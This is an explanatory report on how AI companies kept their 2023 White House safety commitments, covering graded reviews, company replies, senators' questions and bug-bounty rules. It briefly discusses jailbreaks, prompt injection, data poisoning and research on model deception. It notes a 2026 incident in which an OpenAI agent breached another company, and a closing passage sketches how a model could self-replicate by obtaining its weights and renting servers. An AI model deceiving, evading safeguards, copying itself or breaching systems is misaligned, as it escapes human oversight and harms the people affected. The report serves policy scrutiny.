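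OpenAI also replied at great length. It answered under all eight headings, which it had not done in its May post. It cited updates from October 2023 and May 2024, and its published reports on particular models. It listed the GPT-4o report with its August 2024 date but did not mention that the model had launched in May. Microsoft was asked about both the White House commitments and a separate agreement on AI in elections, and replied only about the elections.

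The Brennan Center published no replies from Meta, IBM, Adobe, Cohere, Nvidia or Scale AI, though those companies may still have published progress posts of their own. Three of them spoke to FedScoop in late 2024, when it asked the signatories whether they would stick to the commitments under President Trump. Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed, but FedScoop quoted neither company on its progress so far. IBM used its statement to argue against burdensome regulation, including mandatory third-party audits.

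## How did MIT Technology Review grade the eight commitments?

MIT Technology Review rated the first seven companies' progress "very good" on two commitments and "good" on three, and concluded that "more work is needed" on the other three. The grades appeared on 22 July 2024, the day after the anniversary, in Heikkilä's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Each grade is for the companies as a group, so readers can't tell which company did best or worst. Most of the evidence came from the companies themselves.

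### Questions, replies and reviewers

Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote the article, asked the first seven companies what they had done on the commitments. Six replied, and Inflection declined to comment. Two outside experts reviewed the replies for the magazine: Merve Hickok, president of the research and advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford University researcher who studies large AI models and their effects on society. Heikkilä also interviewed Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley.

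The magazine presented the grades as its own assessment. Five of the eight were "good" or better, but Hickok sounded more pessimistic. Her overall view was that the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights, as Hindi (2024) reported in *Hickok* for the University of Michigan, where Hickok lectures. These judgements are compatible, because a company can keep a modest promise and still do much less than a critic thinks it should.

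Heikkilä graded the companies against the short summaries in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet for the July 2023 announcement. The companies had also agreed to a longer text, which is stricter in some places and more lenient in others. Several grades look different when compared with the longer text.

### Very good: research and society's greatest challenges

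The two highest grades went to commitments that large, rich AI laboratories can meet fairly easily. Heikkilä acknowledged this about commitment 7, which covers research on the risks AI poses to society.

Heikkilä found plenty of research to cite. Anthropic had published work on deception by AI models, discrimination and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Google DeepMind had released tests for dangerous capabilities and a study of how people misuse generative AI. Microsoft had promised $20 million in computing credits through the National AI Research Resource, a government pilot that gives researchers access to computing power. She also noted critics' complaint that safety research takes attention and money away from more immediate harms such as bias and discrimination.

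This complaint is relevant to the grade because the title of commitment 7 singles out bias, discrimination and privacy. The longer text also mentions AI safety research, so Anthropic's work on deception counts, but a company could do a lot of safety research and very little on privacy. Anthropic told the magazine that it had researchers working on societal risks and privacy. When Wang and colleagues later searched Anthropic's public documents, they found no relevant evidence that the company was advancing privacy. Anthropic may well have had such researchers, but the magazine relied on the company's description of them.

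For commitment 8, on using AI against society's greatest challenges, the strongest examples in Heikkilä's article were Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and how they interact, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Microsoft had used AI and satellite images to help respond to wildfires in Maui, Hawaii. Heikkilä found some of this work exciting. She conceded that no company had yet used AI to prevent cancer, but thought that was a high bar.

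Other examples were weaker because they described what customers had done. The drug company Pfizer had used Anthropic's Claude to study trends in cancer research, and Amazon again cited its customer Gilead. It's debatable whether selling software to a drug company counts as keeping a promise to society. Bommasani later co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues, who gave Amazon no credit for its customers' work on drug development and energy use because the services were "commercial by nature". They also gave Anthropic no credit under commitment 8.

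The fact sheet's summary of commitment 8 also leaves out the promises on training and public understanding of AI, and a grade based mainly on scientific tools doesn't cover them. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 16 signatories had done enough to help citizens understand the technology, though their standard was strict. They gave no credit for Microsoft and OpenAI's $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, because its stated aim covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limits or effects.

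### Good: testing, security and watermarking

#### Commitment 1: red-teaming

All six companies that replied told Heikkilä they used both internal and external testers. Anthropic gave the most concrete answer, saying it had worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, to test Claude 3.5 before release. It had also let METR, a research nonprofit, do an initial evaluation of how well the model could act on its own. OpenAI described a team that tests whether its models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta said it had evaluated Llama 3 for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.

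"External testing" covered a wide range of activities. Microsoft cited NewsGuard's test of its image generator, which was useful but very different from asking biologists whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft no credit for external red-teaming because they could not tell whether outside experts had red-teamed its models.

Bommasani objected mainly that companies had reported actions without showing their effects. For example, Amazon and Anthropic had told the magazine that they were working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and he wanted specifics about how that work reduced the risk. This is reasonable, and a company could in principle respond by reporting how often its model produced abusive material in tests before and after a change, much as Microsoft did with NewsGuard's problem prompts.

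Bommasani did not hold companies to this standard in his own later study with Wang and colleagues, a much more systematic review that still mostly counted activities. They gave Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI credit for protecting children because the companies had partnerships with Thorn or similar organisations. They explained that the commitment was too vague to support more than a minimum standard, and that they had credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta received credit although, as they noted, the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

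Hickok wanted independent researchers to have wider access to the companies' models. Heikkilä reported this next to the grade, which was still "good".

#### Commitment 3: protecting model weights

The magazine's "good" for security is the hardest grade to justify from the evidence in the article. All six companies told Heikkilä that they had taken extra measures to protect their models, and her only caveat was that there seemed to be little agreement on the best way to do it. But several of the measures have little to do with stopping someone from stealing model weights:

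- Google had launched an AI Cyber Defense Initiative, which is mainly about using AI to improve cybersecurity in general.
- OpenAI ran a grant programme for researchers building cyber defences. It had also announced six security measures, which do concern its own models, but it was still developing them.
- Amazon described defences against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from, and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to make a model ignore its instructions. Both are attacks on how a model behaves.

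Microsoft and Anthropic gave more relevant answers, similar to those in their own posts. Anthropic had published details of its access controls within days of making the commitments.

The longer text is more specific. One of its three measures is a programme to detect insider threats, and of the six companies that replied, Wang and colleagues found public evidence of one only at Anthropic. The others may have had one without saying so, but the magazine could have asked each company whether it had taken each of the three measures.

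#### Commitment 5: marking AI-made content

The evidence for commitment 5 was better because much of it was products that outsiders could examine. According to Heikkilä, Google had extended its SynthID watermark from images to text, audio and video. Meta had built Stable Signature for images and AudioSeal for speech. Amazon and OpenAI cited the image tools described in their posts, and OpenAI also had a watermark for its custom voice model. Anthropic again had nothing to watermark. Several of the companies had also joined the coalition behind the C2PA standard.

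Heikkilä noted that watermarking was still experimental and unreliable, but she considered it better than nothing in a busy election year. Her grade therefore rewarded the companies for building and adopting the technology, whether or not it worked well. Commitment 5 calls for "robust" mechanisms, so a stricter grader would have checked how often the watermarks survive.

Bommasani thought the companies naturally preferred technical approaches to risk. He questioned whether watermarking addressed the social concerns that make people want to know if content came from a machine. Even with a perfect watermark, a voter could learn that a picture is artificial and still believe the story that came with it. The commitment also doesn't cover fakes made with tools from companies that never signed.

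### More work is needed: sharing information, outside scrutiny and public reports

#### Commitment 2: sharing information

The companies' main evidence of information sharing was their membership of relevant organisations. All six that replied were in the Frontier Model Forum, and all of the first seven were in the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Several also mentioned work with academics, such as Google's contribution to a shared safety benchmark. Heikkilä couldn't tell how much of this would lead to real change and how much was for show.

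Bommasani doubted that working through the Forum, a nonprofit that the companies fund, was in the spirit of the commitment. But he thought it could let competitors tell each other about safety problems, which they don't normally do. Even if the public learned nothing, he said, the companies could work out together how to reduce the risks.

If commitment 2 is meant to warn other developers about a new way around a model's safeguards, a private forum is probably the best place to do it, since publishing the method would help attackers. But the fact sheet also includes governments, academics and civil society among the recipients. If the purpose is to inform them, the companies' funding of the forum matters more, because a body that depends on its members' money has little reason to pass on embarrassing information about those members.

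The longer text requires much less than the fact sheet suggests. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, and to join or set up a forum that "can" pass on news of emerging risks. All six had joined one, so on a literal reading they had done most of what they promised. To show that the forum was useful, they would have needed an example of one company changing what it did because of another's warning, and the article contains none.

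Some companies also defined information sharing broadly. Wang and colleagues noted that Meta claimed to have met this commitment by publishing material on what its models can and can't do. They counted that as public reporting instead, and gave credit for information sharing only where companies exchanged information they had not already made public.

#### Commitment 4: letting outsiders find flaws

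Five of the six companies that replied had bug bounties covering their AI systems. The sixth, Amazon, had a form on its website for reporting vulnerabilities, as did Anthropic. Heikkilä liked the bounties but thought they were nowhere near comprehensive enough, and wished the companies had shared examples of successful third-party audits.

Nonnecke warned that it would probably take years to learn how to audit AI well. The difficulty is partly technical, but auditors also have to decide which effects on people to measure and what counts as a bad result. She worried that the first companies to commission audits could set a poor precedent by having auditors examine only some risks. For instance, if an early audit covered security flaws but not discrimination, later companies might copy it and say they had been audited.

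Her concern is sensible, but in the White House text, commitment 4 covers only a bug bounty or something similar, not audits. Five of the six companies had one. Read literally, commitment 4 was therefore among the best kept of the eight, yet it received one of the lowest grades. The magazine graded the companies on whether outsiders could examine AI systems properly, which is arguably the more important question but not what the companies had promised.

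#### Commitment 6: public reports on models

Companies usually responded to the public reporting commitment with a model card. Heikkilä observed that the commitment left a lot of room for interpretation, so companies could meet it while disclosing very different amounts. She also mentioned Microsoft's transparency report.

She explained the low grade mostly by citing Hickok's list of things the companies had not disclosed, many of which are not in the text of commitment 6. But the companies did commit to reporting the results of adversarial testing, and missing results are a good reason for a low grade. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported such results for their flagship models at the end of 2024. Amazon, Google and Meta had described how they tested their models but had not reported the results.

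### Why openness to outsiders got the lowest grades

The three lowest grades went to commitments about giving information or access to people outside the companies: other developers and governments (commitment 2), people looking for flaws (commitment 4), and the public (commitment 6). Hickok's reservation about red-teaming also concerned outside access.

The obvious explanation is that the companies were worse at openness than at other things. They had commercial reasons to be less open. Watermarking tools and scientific discoveries bring good publicity, whereas a frank report on a model's failures could help competitors, journalists and people suing the company.

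Some of the difference between "good" for security and "more work is needed" for public reports may come from what the magazine could see. A journalist can read a model card and notice that test results are missing, but can't inspect a company's servers to check whether too many employees have access to the model's weights. If a company says its security has improved and there is no sign of a theft, an outsider has little evidence to dispute the claim.

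### How much weight can the grades bear?

The method had advantages over reading what the companies had chosen to publish, because Heikkilä questioned them directly and covered all eight commitments. Amazon's two posts that July, for example, didn't mention commitments 3 and 4, but the company told the magazine about its security measures and its form for reporting vulnerabilities. The reviewers also made it harder for companies to get credit for just listing their activities, and their comments appear beside the grades, so readers can see some of the reasons to disagree. Wang and colleagues, whose own study came a year later, called the article the most comprehensive analysis of the subject apart from theirs. Bommasani worked on both, so the praise isn't independent, but no more thorough review from July 2024 is known.

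The grading is harder to defend because the magazine published no criteria. Readers can't tell what separates "good" from "very good", or whether "more work is needed" was the lowest grade available. More work was surely needed on watermarking too, since Heikkilä described the technology as unreliable. It is also unclear whether the grades reflect how much the companies had done, how much it helped, or how close they came to keeping the promise. The amount of work seems to have mattered most for commitment 7, and how much it helped for commitment 4.

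Grading the commitments requires judgement even with clear criteria. Wang and colleagues wrote criteria for each of their 30 indicators and had two people score every company separately. The two disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, about a quarter, before the whole team settled the differences. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Broad grades without published criteria would probably produce at least as much disagreement, so the gap between "good" and "very good" probably means little.

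The companies were also the main source of evidence about their own conduct, and the magazine had few ways of checking their answers. Wang and colleagues described the replies as brief, and Heikkilä attributed many of the claims to the companies. CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation* reports that Nonnecke said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", and that people should consider whether the companies were verifying themselves rigorously. The commitments were vague enough that each company could decide what counted as keeping them and then describe whatever it had done.

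Grading the companies as a group also hid the differences between them. The table compares the magazine's grades with the scores Wang and colleagues gave the six companies that replied. Those scores are based on public documents up to the end of 2024, so they are more useful for seeing how far the companies differed than for judging where each stood in July 2024.

| Commitment | Magazine's grade for the group | Highest score among the six | Lowest score among the six |
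|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Good | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 33% (Amazon, Microsoft) |
| 2. Information sharing | More work is needed | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 75% (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft) |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Good | 67% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 0% (Meta) |
| 4. Rewarding reports of flaws | More work is needed | 100% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 50% (Amazon, Google, Meta) |
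| 5. Marking AI-made content | Good | 100% (all six) | 100% (all six) |
| 6. Public reports on models | More work is needed | 100% (Anthropic) | 71% (Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Very good | 100% (Google) | 50% (Anthropic) |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Very good | 67% (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 0% (Anthropic) |

The widest gaps, of 67 percentage points, are under commitments 1, 3 and 8, which the magazine graded "good" or "very good". The "good" for security applied to Meta, although Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta had put any of the measures in place for its Llama models. The "very good" for commitment 8 applied to Anthropic, which scored zero on that commitment.

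Some of these gaps are less dramatic than they look. Commitments 1, 3 and 8 have only three indicators each, so a gap of 67 points means that one company satisfied two more indicators than another. Amazon's low score for red-teaming is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues found no evidence that outsiders had red-teamed its models but noted elsewhere in the study that Amazon reported using external red-teaming. Under commitment 4, they scored new bounties and the extension of old ones separately, so a company that did only one could get half marks, even though the text offers them as alternatives. Anthropic came last for research on societal risks partly because a company gets a single point for advancing AI safety research, however much it does.

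Even so, the differences are large enough that a group grade is a poor guide to any one company, especially Inflection, which was one of the seven companies graded but supplied none of the evidence.

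## Which questions did the companies leave unanswered?

When the companies left a question about the commitments unanswered, they usually listed activities when asked about results, or replied about a different promise. They seldom refused outright to answer. The best-documented case is a letter of twelve questions that five senators sent to OpenAI on 22 July 2024, the day MIT Technology Review published its grades. OpenAI clearly answered three of the questions. The senators' only request about the White House commitments was for documentation of how OpenAI planned to meet them, which it apparently did not send.

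### Inflection's refusal to comment

Of the first seven companies, only Inflection declined to comment to MIT Technology Review. Its co-founder and chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had left for Microsoft in March 2024, Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff, and the company had turned from its chatbot to selling AI to businesses. Inflection may have had few people left who had worked on the commitments, or little to report.

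So the refusal is weak evidence that Inflection had broken a promise. But Inflection had made the commitments, not Suleyman personally, and nothing in them releases a company whose leaders leave. Inflection could also reply in full when it wanted to, as it did to the Brennan Center six months later. It admitted several gaps then, so a frank answer in July 2024 would presumably have been at least as awkward.

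Companies may also fail to answer for mundane reasons. The Brennan Center emailed Amazon's press office a week before Christmas 2024 and set a deadline of 16 January. Amazon replied 12 days late, citing "multiple unexpected absences". The Brennan Center published no reply from Adobe, Cohere and some other companies, but its emails may never have reached anyone at those companies who could answer them.

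### Red-teaming without results

Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital policy advocacy group, thought outsiders could learn very little from the companies' claims about red-teaming. In Transformer's anniversary article, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he said "We don't actually know the results of their red teaming" and that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what they were testing for. He thought they had mostly assembled "the trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through.

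Fergusson's complaint about results was too broad, because OpenAI and Anthropic published some. It fits Amazon, Google and Meta better, which described their tests but not the results.

The companies' answers about what they test for became somewhat more specific over time. Amazon told the Brennan Center in January 2025 that it had worked with other companies on ways to red-team its new Nova models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for the ability to deceive. This was an improvement on its July 2024 post, which mentioned neither subject, but Amazon still didn't say how the models performed.

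Google's reply to the Brennan Center on commitment 1 is similar. It described a $10 million fund for outside safety research, continuous red-teaming of its frontier models and a new team that looks for content-related risks. The closest thing to a result was a product change. Google had restricted the kinds of election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, but it didn't say whether red-teaming had led to this.

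The people asking the questions were partly responsible for these answers. The Brennan Center asked for the "specific actions" each company had taken, and MIT Technology Review asked what the companies had done, so a list of activities was a fair reply to both. More precise questions sometimes got more informative answers. Transformer asked Meta whether it tested its models for the ability to copy themselves, which commitment 1 lists as something to examine. A spokesperson said that Meta didn't test for this specifically, but did assess whether models could act autonomously in cyberattacks.

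Under commitment 6, the companies had promised to disclose some results without being asked. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, wanted disclosure to be compulsory. In his Senate testimony (Saunders, 2024), he argued that companies must share test results, and he supported mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself about AI as capable as humans.

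Merve Hickok, one of MIT Technology Review's two expert reviewers, had a much longer list of things she wanted companies to disclose:

- how they govern themselves
- their financial ties with one another
- where their training data comes from
- how they train their models
- safety incidents
- energy use

The White House text includes hardly any of the items on Hickok's list. Commitment 2, on sharing information about risks, partly covers safety incidents, but a company can keep that commitment by telling a private forum. The list is therefore more useful as a proposal for what a law should require than as a list of broken promises.

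Her point about financial ties bears most directly on the anniversary reviews. By July 2024, Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and Inflection, and Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic. Of the first seven companies, only Meta neither had a stake in another nor had one as an investor. The commitments depend partly on companies warning one another and governments about problems, and a company may be slower to report problems at a business it partly owns.

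### The rushed testing of GPT-4o

The senators wrote to OpenAI after several months of bad press for the company. The story most relevant to the White House commitments was the Washington Post's July report that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

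OpenAI's account was less alarming. A member of the team that ran the tests said he had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed with company leaders to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests revealed anything worrying. The team also did dry runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

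The fallback plan is decent evidence that the tests could have changed what OpenAI released. But the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time for its review. Even the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. They were upset that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought, which is a complaint about how OpenAI would handle a more dangerous model later.

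That procedure was OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, not the White House text. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) went further than the Post, asserting that the rush undermined the July 2023 pledge. This is hard to establish because commitment 1 sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4o was too small an advance on GPT-4 for commitment 1 to apply. Instead, Held presented the tests as compliance with the commitments, so it is fair to ask for evidence that OpenAI had complied.

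Whistleblowers had also complained to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from raising concerns with the government. There had been reports, too, about a hack and a separate promise of computing power for safety research.

### Twelve questions and one reply

Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King signed the letter to OpenAI (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They called the White House commitments "an important step" towards public trust and gave the company until 13 August to reply.

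OpenAI first posted several statements on X about its safety committee, its Preparedness Framework and its revised employment contracts. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (2024) described these as a possible response to the letter. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, formally replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline.

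The evidence on Kwon's letter is second-hand. NDTV (2024) published a short news report on it. In *AI #76* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted part of the letter and compared it with the senators' questions. He is a harsh critic of OpenAI, so his summary may be ungenerous. In the table, "not answered" means that neither source includes an answer from Kwon, though his full letter may contain more.

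| The senators' question | OpenAI's reply, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its pledge of 20% of computing power for safety, and by what steps? | Yes, without the steps | Partly answered |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent agreements not to criticise the company? | Yes, unless the agreement binds both sides | Answered |
| 3. Will it drop other terms that could punish staff for speaking out, such as stopping them from selling shares? | It won't cancel shares that staff have already earned; nothing on selling them | Not answered |
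| 4. How can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, what happens next, and has anyone raised cybersecurity concerns? | Staff can use an anonymous line; nothing on the rest | Partly answered |
| 5. How does it prevent theft of its models and research? | Restricted access, technical controls and policies, in general terms | Partly answered |
| 6. Does it follow the whistleblowing and non-retaliation rules it sets for suppliers? | It has a staff handbook and the anonymous line; no stated commitment on retaliation | Partly answered |
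| 7. Can independent experts test its systems before release? | Yes | Answered |
| 8. Does it plan to involve independent experts in testing and governance? | Yes, at least for testing | Answered |
| 9. Will it give US agencies its next major model to test before deployment? | No commitment | Not answered |
| 10. How does it monitor released models, what misuse has it seen, and how large must a problem be before it notices? | It has caught and shut out some malicious users | Partly answered |
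| 11. Will it publish assessments of the effects of models already in use? | Nothing | Not answered |
| 12. Can it provide documentation of how it plans to meet its White House commitments? | It cited the commitments, without a plan | Not answered |

Mowshowitz was stricter on some of these. He gave OpenAI no credit on question 6, for example, though an anonymous line is one of the channels the senators asked about. He also faulted the company for not saying what percentage of its computing power goes to safety, but the senators asked for that figure only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the pledge.

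Question 12, the only one that mentions the White House commitments, was quite easy to answer. A year after OpenAI made the commitments, the senators asked how it planned to meet them, not whether it had. They also asked only about "safety and security" commitments. In the White House text those headings cover commitments 1 to 4, so OpenAI could arguably have left watermarking, public reports and research on societal risks out of its answer.

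OpenAI had plenty of material for answering question 12, and a shorter version of its later reply to the Brennan Center would have been enough. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI thought the question mattered much, since the press was far more interested in computing power and employment contracts.

Several of the other questions relate to the commitments without naming them. Question 5 is about the theft of model weights, as is commitment 3, and questions 7 and 8 are about the outside testers that commitment 1 requires. OpenAI's "yes" to question 7 was probably true, since it had brought in outside experts for GPT-4o. The senators cited the Post's story in a footnote to that question, but in none of their twelve questions did they ask about the rushed week, how long testing takes, or who can delay a launch. OpenAI could therefore answer question 7 honestly without addressing the complaint that had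 prompted it.

In Question 10, the senators asked OpenAI what patterns of misuse it had seen and how big a problem had to be before its monitoring was highly likely to catch it. Instead of giving these findings, OpenAI pointed to malicious users it had already caught. Those cases show that its monitoring catches some misuse, but not how large a problem it could miss.

Kwon did cite some actions that count in OpenAI's favour. Mowshowitz credited the company with holding back Voice Engine, which imitates voices, and Sora, which makes video, at least partly because of safety concerns, though he noted that it also had practical reasons.

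OpenAI later partly answered question 9. On 1 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company was working with the US AI Safety Institute on an agreement to provide early access to its next foundation model. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* presented this as already happening, while Mowshowitz pointed out that working on an agreement is not the same as having one. The institute announced a signed agreement on 29 August.

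### The 20% pledge was a different promise

Much of the coverage of Kwon's reply concerned a pledge that is not among the eight White House commitments. On 5 July 2023, 16 days before the White House event, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The nearest White House promise is commitment 7, which mentions advancing AI safety research but sets no amount. Whether OpenAI kept the 20% pledge therefore doesn't determine whether it kept the eight commitments.

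There was good reason to ask about the pledge, since about half a dozen sources had told Fortune (2024) that the Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised, and OpenAI had disbanded the team by May 2024. Kwon replied that OpenAI was upholding the pledge and that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

Mowshowitz called this a lie. OpenAI has a partial defence, because it said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute. But the computing power was meant for solving the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. Making today's chatbot safer is useful, but it is a different project, so OpenAI appears to have confirmed a looser promise than the one it made.

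The size of the pledge also confused people. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but the senators asked about 20% of its computing resources, and NDTV described the promise the same way. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 500 a few years later, the pledge would still be for 20 units, only 4% of the new total. OpenAI could also leave most of the work until 2027 and still technically keep the promise. A list of the steps it had taken, which question 1 requested, would have helped outsiders judge whether it was likely to do so.

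### Which omissions can the companies justify?

Security is the best reason for a company to withhold information. It applies to the details of how OpenAI guards its models (question 5), and to test results that would show someone how to get help with a weapon, which commitment 6 lets companies leave out. But it wouldn't help an attacker to know which risks a company tested for, who did the testing, how long the testers had and whether the company changed anything afterwards.

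Companies have a commercial reason to withhold much of the information on Hickok's list. Competitors would like to know how a company trains its models and where it gets its data, and they could use energy figures to estimate the size of a training run. Commercial secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not describing how a company governs itself. It doesn't really justify withholding the share of computing power used for safety either, because OpenAI could have given a percentage without revealing the total.

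OpenAI's lawyers may also have advised caution on questions 3, 4 and 6, since the whistleblowers' complaint was about how the company treated staff. This could explain why OpenAI didn't discuss whether employees had raised concerns, though it isn't reported to have given this reason.

The simplest explanation for most of the silence is that nobody could make the companies answer. No commitment required them to report on their overall progress, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that letters like the senators' have no legal force. That is enough to explain Inflection's refusal and OpenAI's silence on questions 11 and 12. It does not excuse withholding red-teaming procedures and adversarial testing results, which the companies had promised to publish for models within scope.

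Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman on 1 August about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. A week later, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent a letter complaining of a "discrepancy" between the company's public comments and reports of its actions, and asking about its protections for whistleblowers.

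Two years later, members of Congress were still getting incomplete answers. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of a July incident in which one of its AI agents had breached another company. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that OpenAI declined and instead described its work on automated shutdown. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient". He told Anthropic the same about its reply, and the Office of Congressman Casar published his complaint that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions.

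## What did critics say was missing?

Critics complained that the companies had done too little to keep the commitments and that the commitments had asked for too little. The second complaint is much easier to defend, because the commitments were worded so loosely that a company could often comply with a weak effort. The loose wording also makes it hard to show that any company broke them.

### Did the companies break their promises?

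The most specific charges in Transformer's one-year article came mainly from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety work for AI Lab Watch. He said the companies had repeatedly failed to meet their commitments, but also that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often with weak implementation. Besides Grant Fergusson's complaint about secrecy and the rushed testing of GPT-4o, the article's evidence was about bug bounties and tests for self-replication.

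#### Bug bounties

Stein-Perlman correctly criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its bug bounty. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the programme's April 2023 launch rules, which ruled out "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. Someone who got ChatGPT to write malicious code could report it on a separate form, but OpenAI wouldn't pay for it.

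Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws in their AI models, but the article said they did not pay for reports of jailbreaks or of ways to get a model to help with misuse. The companies' published rules largely support this.

| Company | AI flaws it paid for | AI flaws it did not normally pay for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security holes in ChatGPT and in its interface for developers | Harmful or false answers with no effect on security |
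| Google | Hidden instructions that alter another user's account; extraction of sensitive training data; theft of a confidential model's exact weights | Jailbreaks in the attacker's own session; false answers |
| Microsoft | Serious security flaws in its assistant, Copilot | Attacks that affect only the attacker; offensive or inaccurate answers |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in its language models, such as extraction of training data | Anything that isn't a privacy or security flaw |

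The rules Google (2023) published in October 2023 are the clearest because they list jailbreaks by name as out of scope. The Microsoft rules come from a version last revised in November 2024, but the revision history shows no change to the exclusions after the anniversary. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) doesn't mention jailbreaks. It invites reports of "integral privacy or security issues", and a jailbreak that produces bomb-making instructions is probably neither.

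These exclusions make sense for an ordinary security programme, which assumes an attacker who harms the company or another user. A jailbreak gives the user the answer they wanted, and any victim has probably never used the product. That is also why jailbreaks matter so much for the risks in commitment 1, such as help with weapons.

The exclusions may not have broken commitment 4, because it gave companies two options. They could reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour, or extend their existing bug bounties to cover their AI systems. Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour. A company could choose the second, add its chatbot to a programme for security holes, and pay nothing to someone who got the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the language was so vague that even a bounty excluding many issues with models "arguably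 complies with the commitment".

If so, the charge against OpenAI is weak too. The article treated OpenAI's exclusion as a failure to meet the commitments, and the exclusions at Google, Microsoft and Meta as technical compliance. But ChatGPT was in OpenAI's programme from the start. OpenAI's rules were narrower than Google's, but only in degree, and Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on commitment 4.

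Critics have a stronger argument when they focus on the commitment's purpose. The companies accepted that their systems might still have weaknesses after red-teaming and promised outsiders an incentive to find them. A form that offers no payment provides little incentive. OpenAI's programme also barred researchers from publishing the flaws they submitted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called this "shortsighted", because a flaw that the company chose not to fix could still endanger the public. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work on companies' policies, add that researchers may hold back for fear of legal action. MIT Technology Review took a similarly broad view of outside scrutiny when it gave commitment 4 a low grade.

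OpenAI had a serious reason for the exclusion. It explained in its rules that safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". People can reword a jailbreak in many ways, so a company might pay for hundreds of versions without fixing the underlying weakness.

Companies can pay for jailbreaks, though, as Anthropic's separate bounty for model safety shows. OpenAI later ran private bounty campaigns on narrow types of harm, including biological risks, while still excluding jailbreaks from its public safety bounty. Such bounties can probably work if companies define the harm narrowly enough. Google has been less willing to try. Its new AI bounty, launched in October 2025 and covered in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, still left jailbreaks out.

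#### Self-replication

The article also charged that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate. This charge has a firmer basis in the text of the commitments. Under commitment 1, the companies promised to give "significant attention" to a list of risks, including self-replication, when designing their red-teaming.

Meta effectively conceded the point when it told Transformer that it instead assessed autonomous cyber capabilities, which are arguably a precursor. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

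Meta's answer is relevant but incomplete, because a test of cyberattacks could miss the easiest way for a model to copy itself onto other computers. To do that, a model would need to obtain its own weights, find machines powerful enough to run them and get them working there. Hacking skills would help with all of this, so a model that is very bad at hacking is less of a worry. But a model with access to money could rent a server instead of hacking into one. And Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models, so a copy of Llama wouldn't have to steal them.

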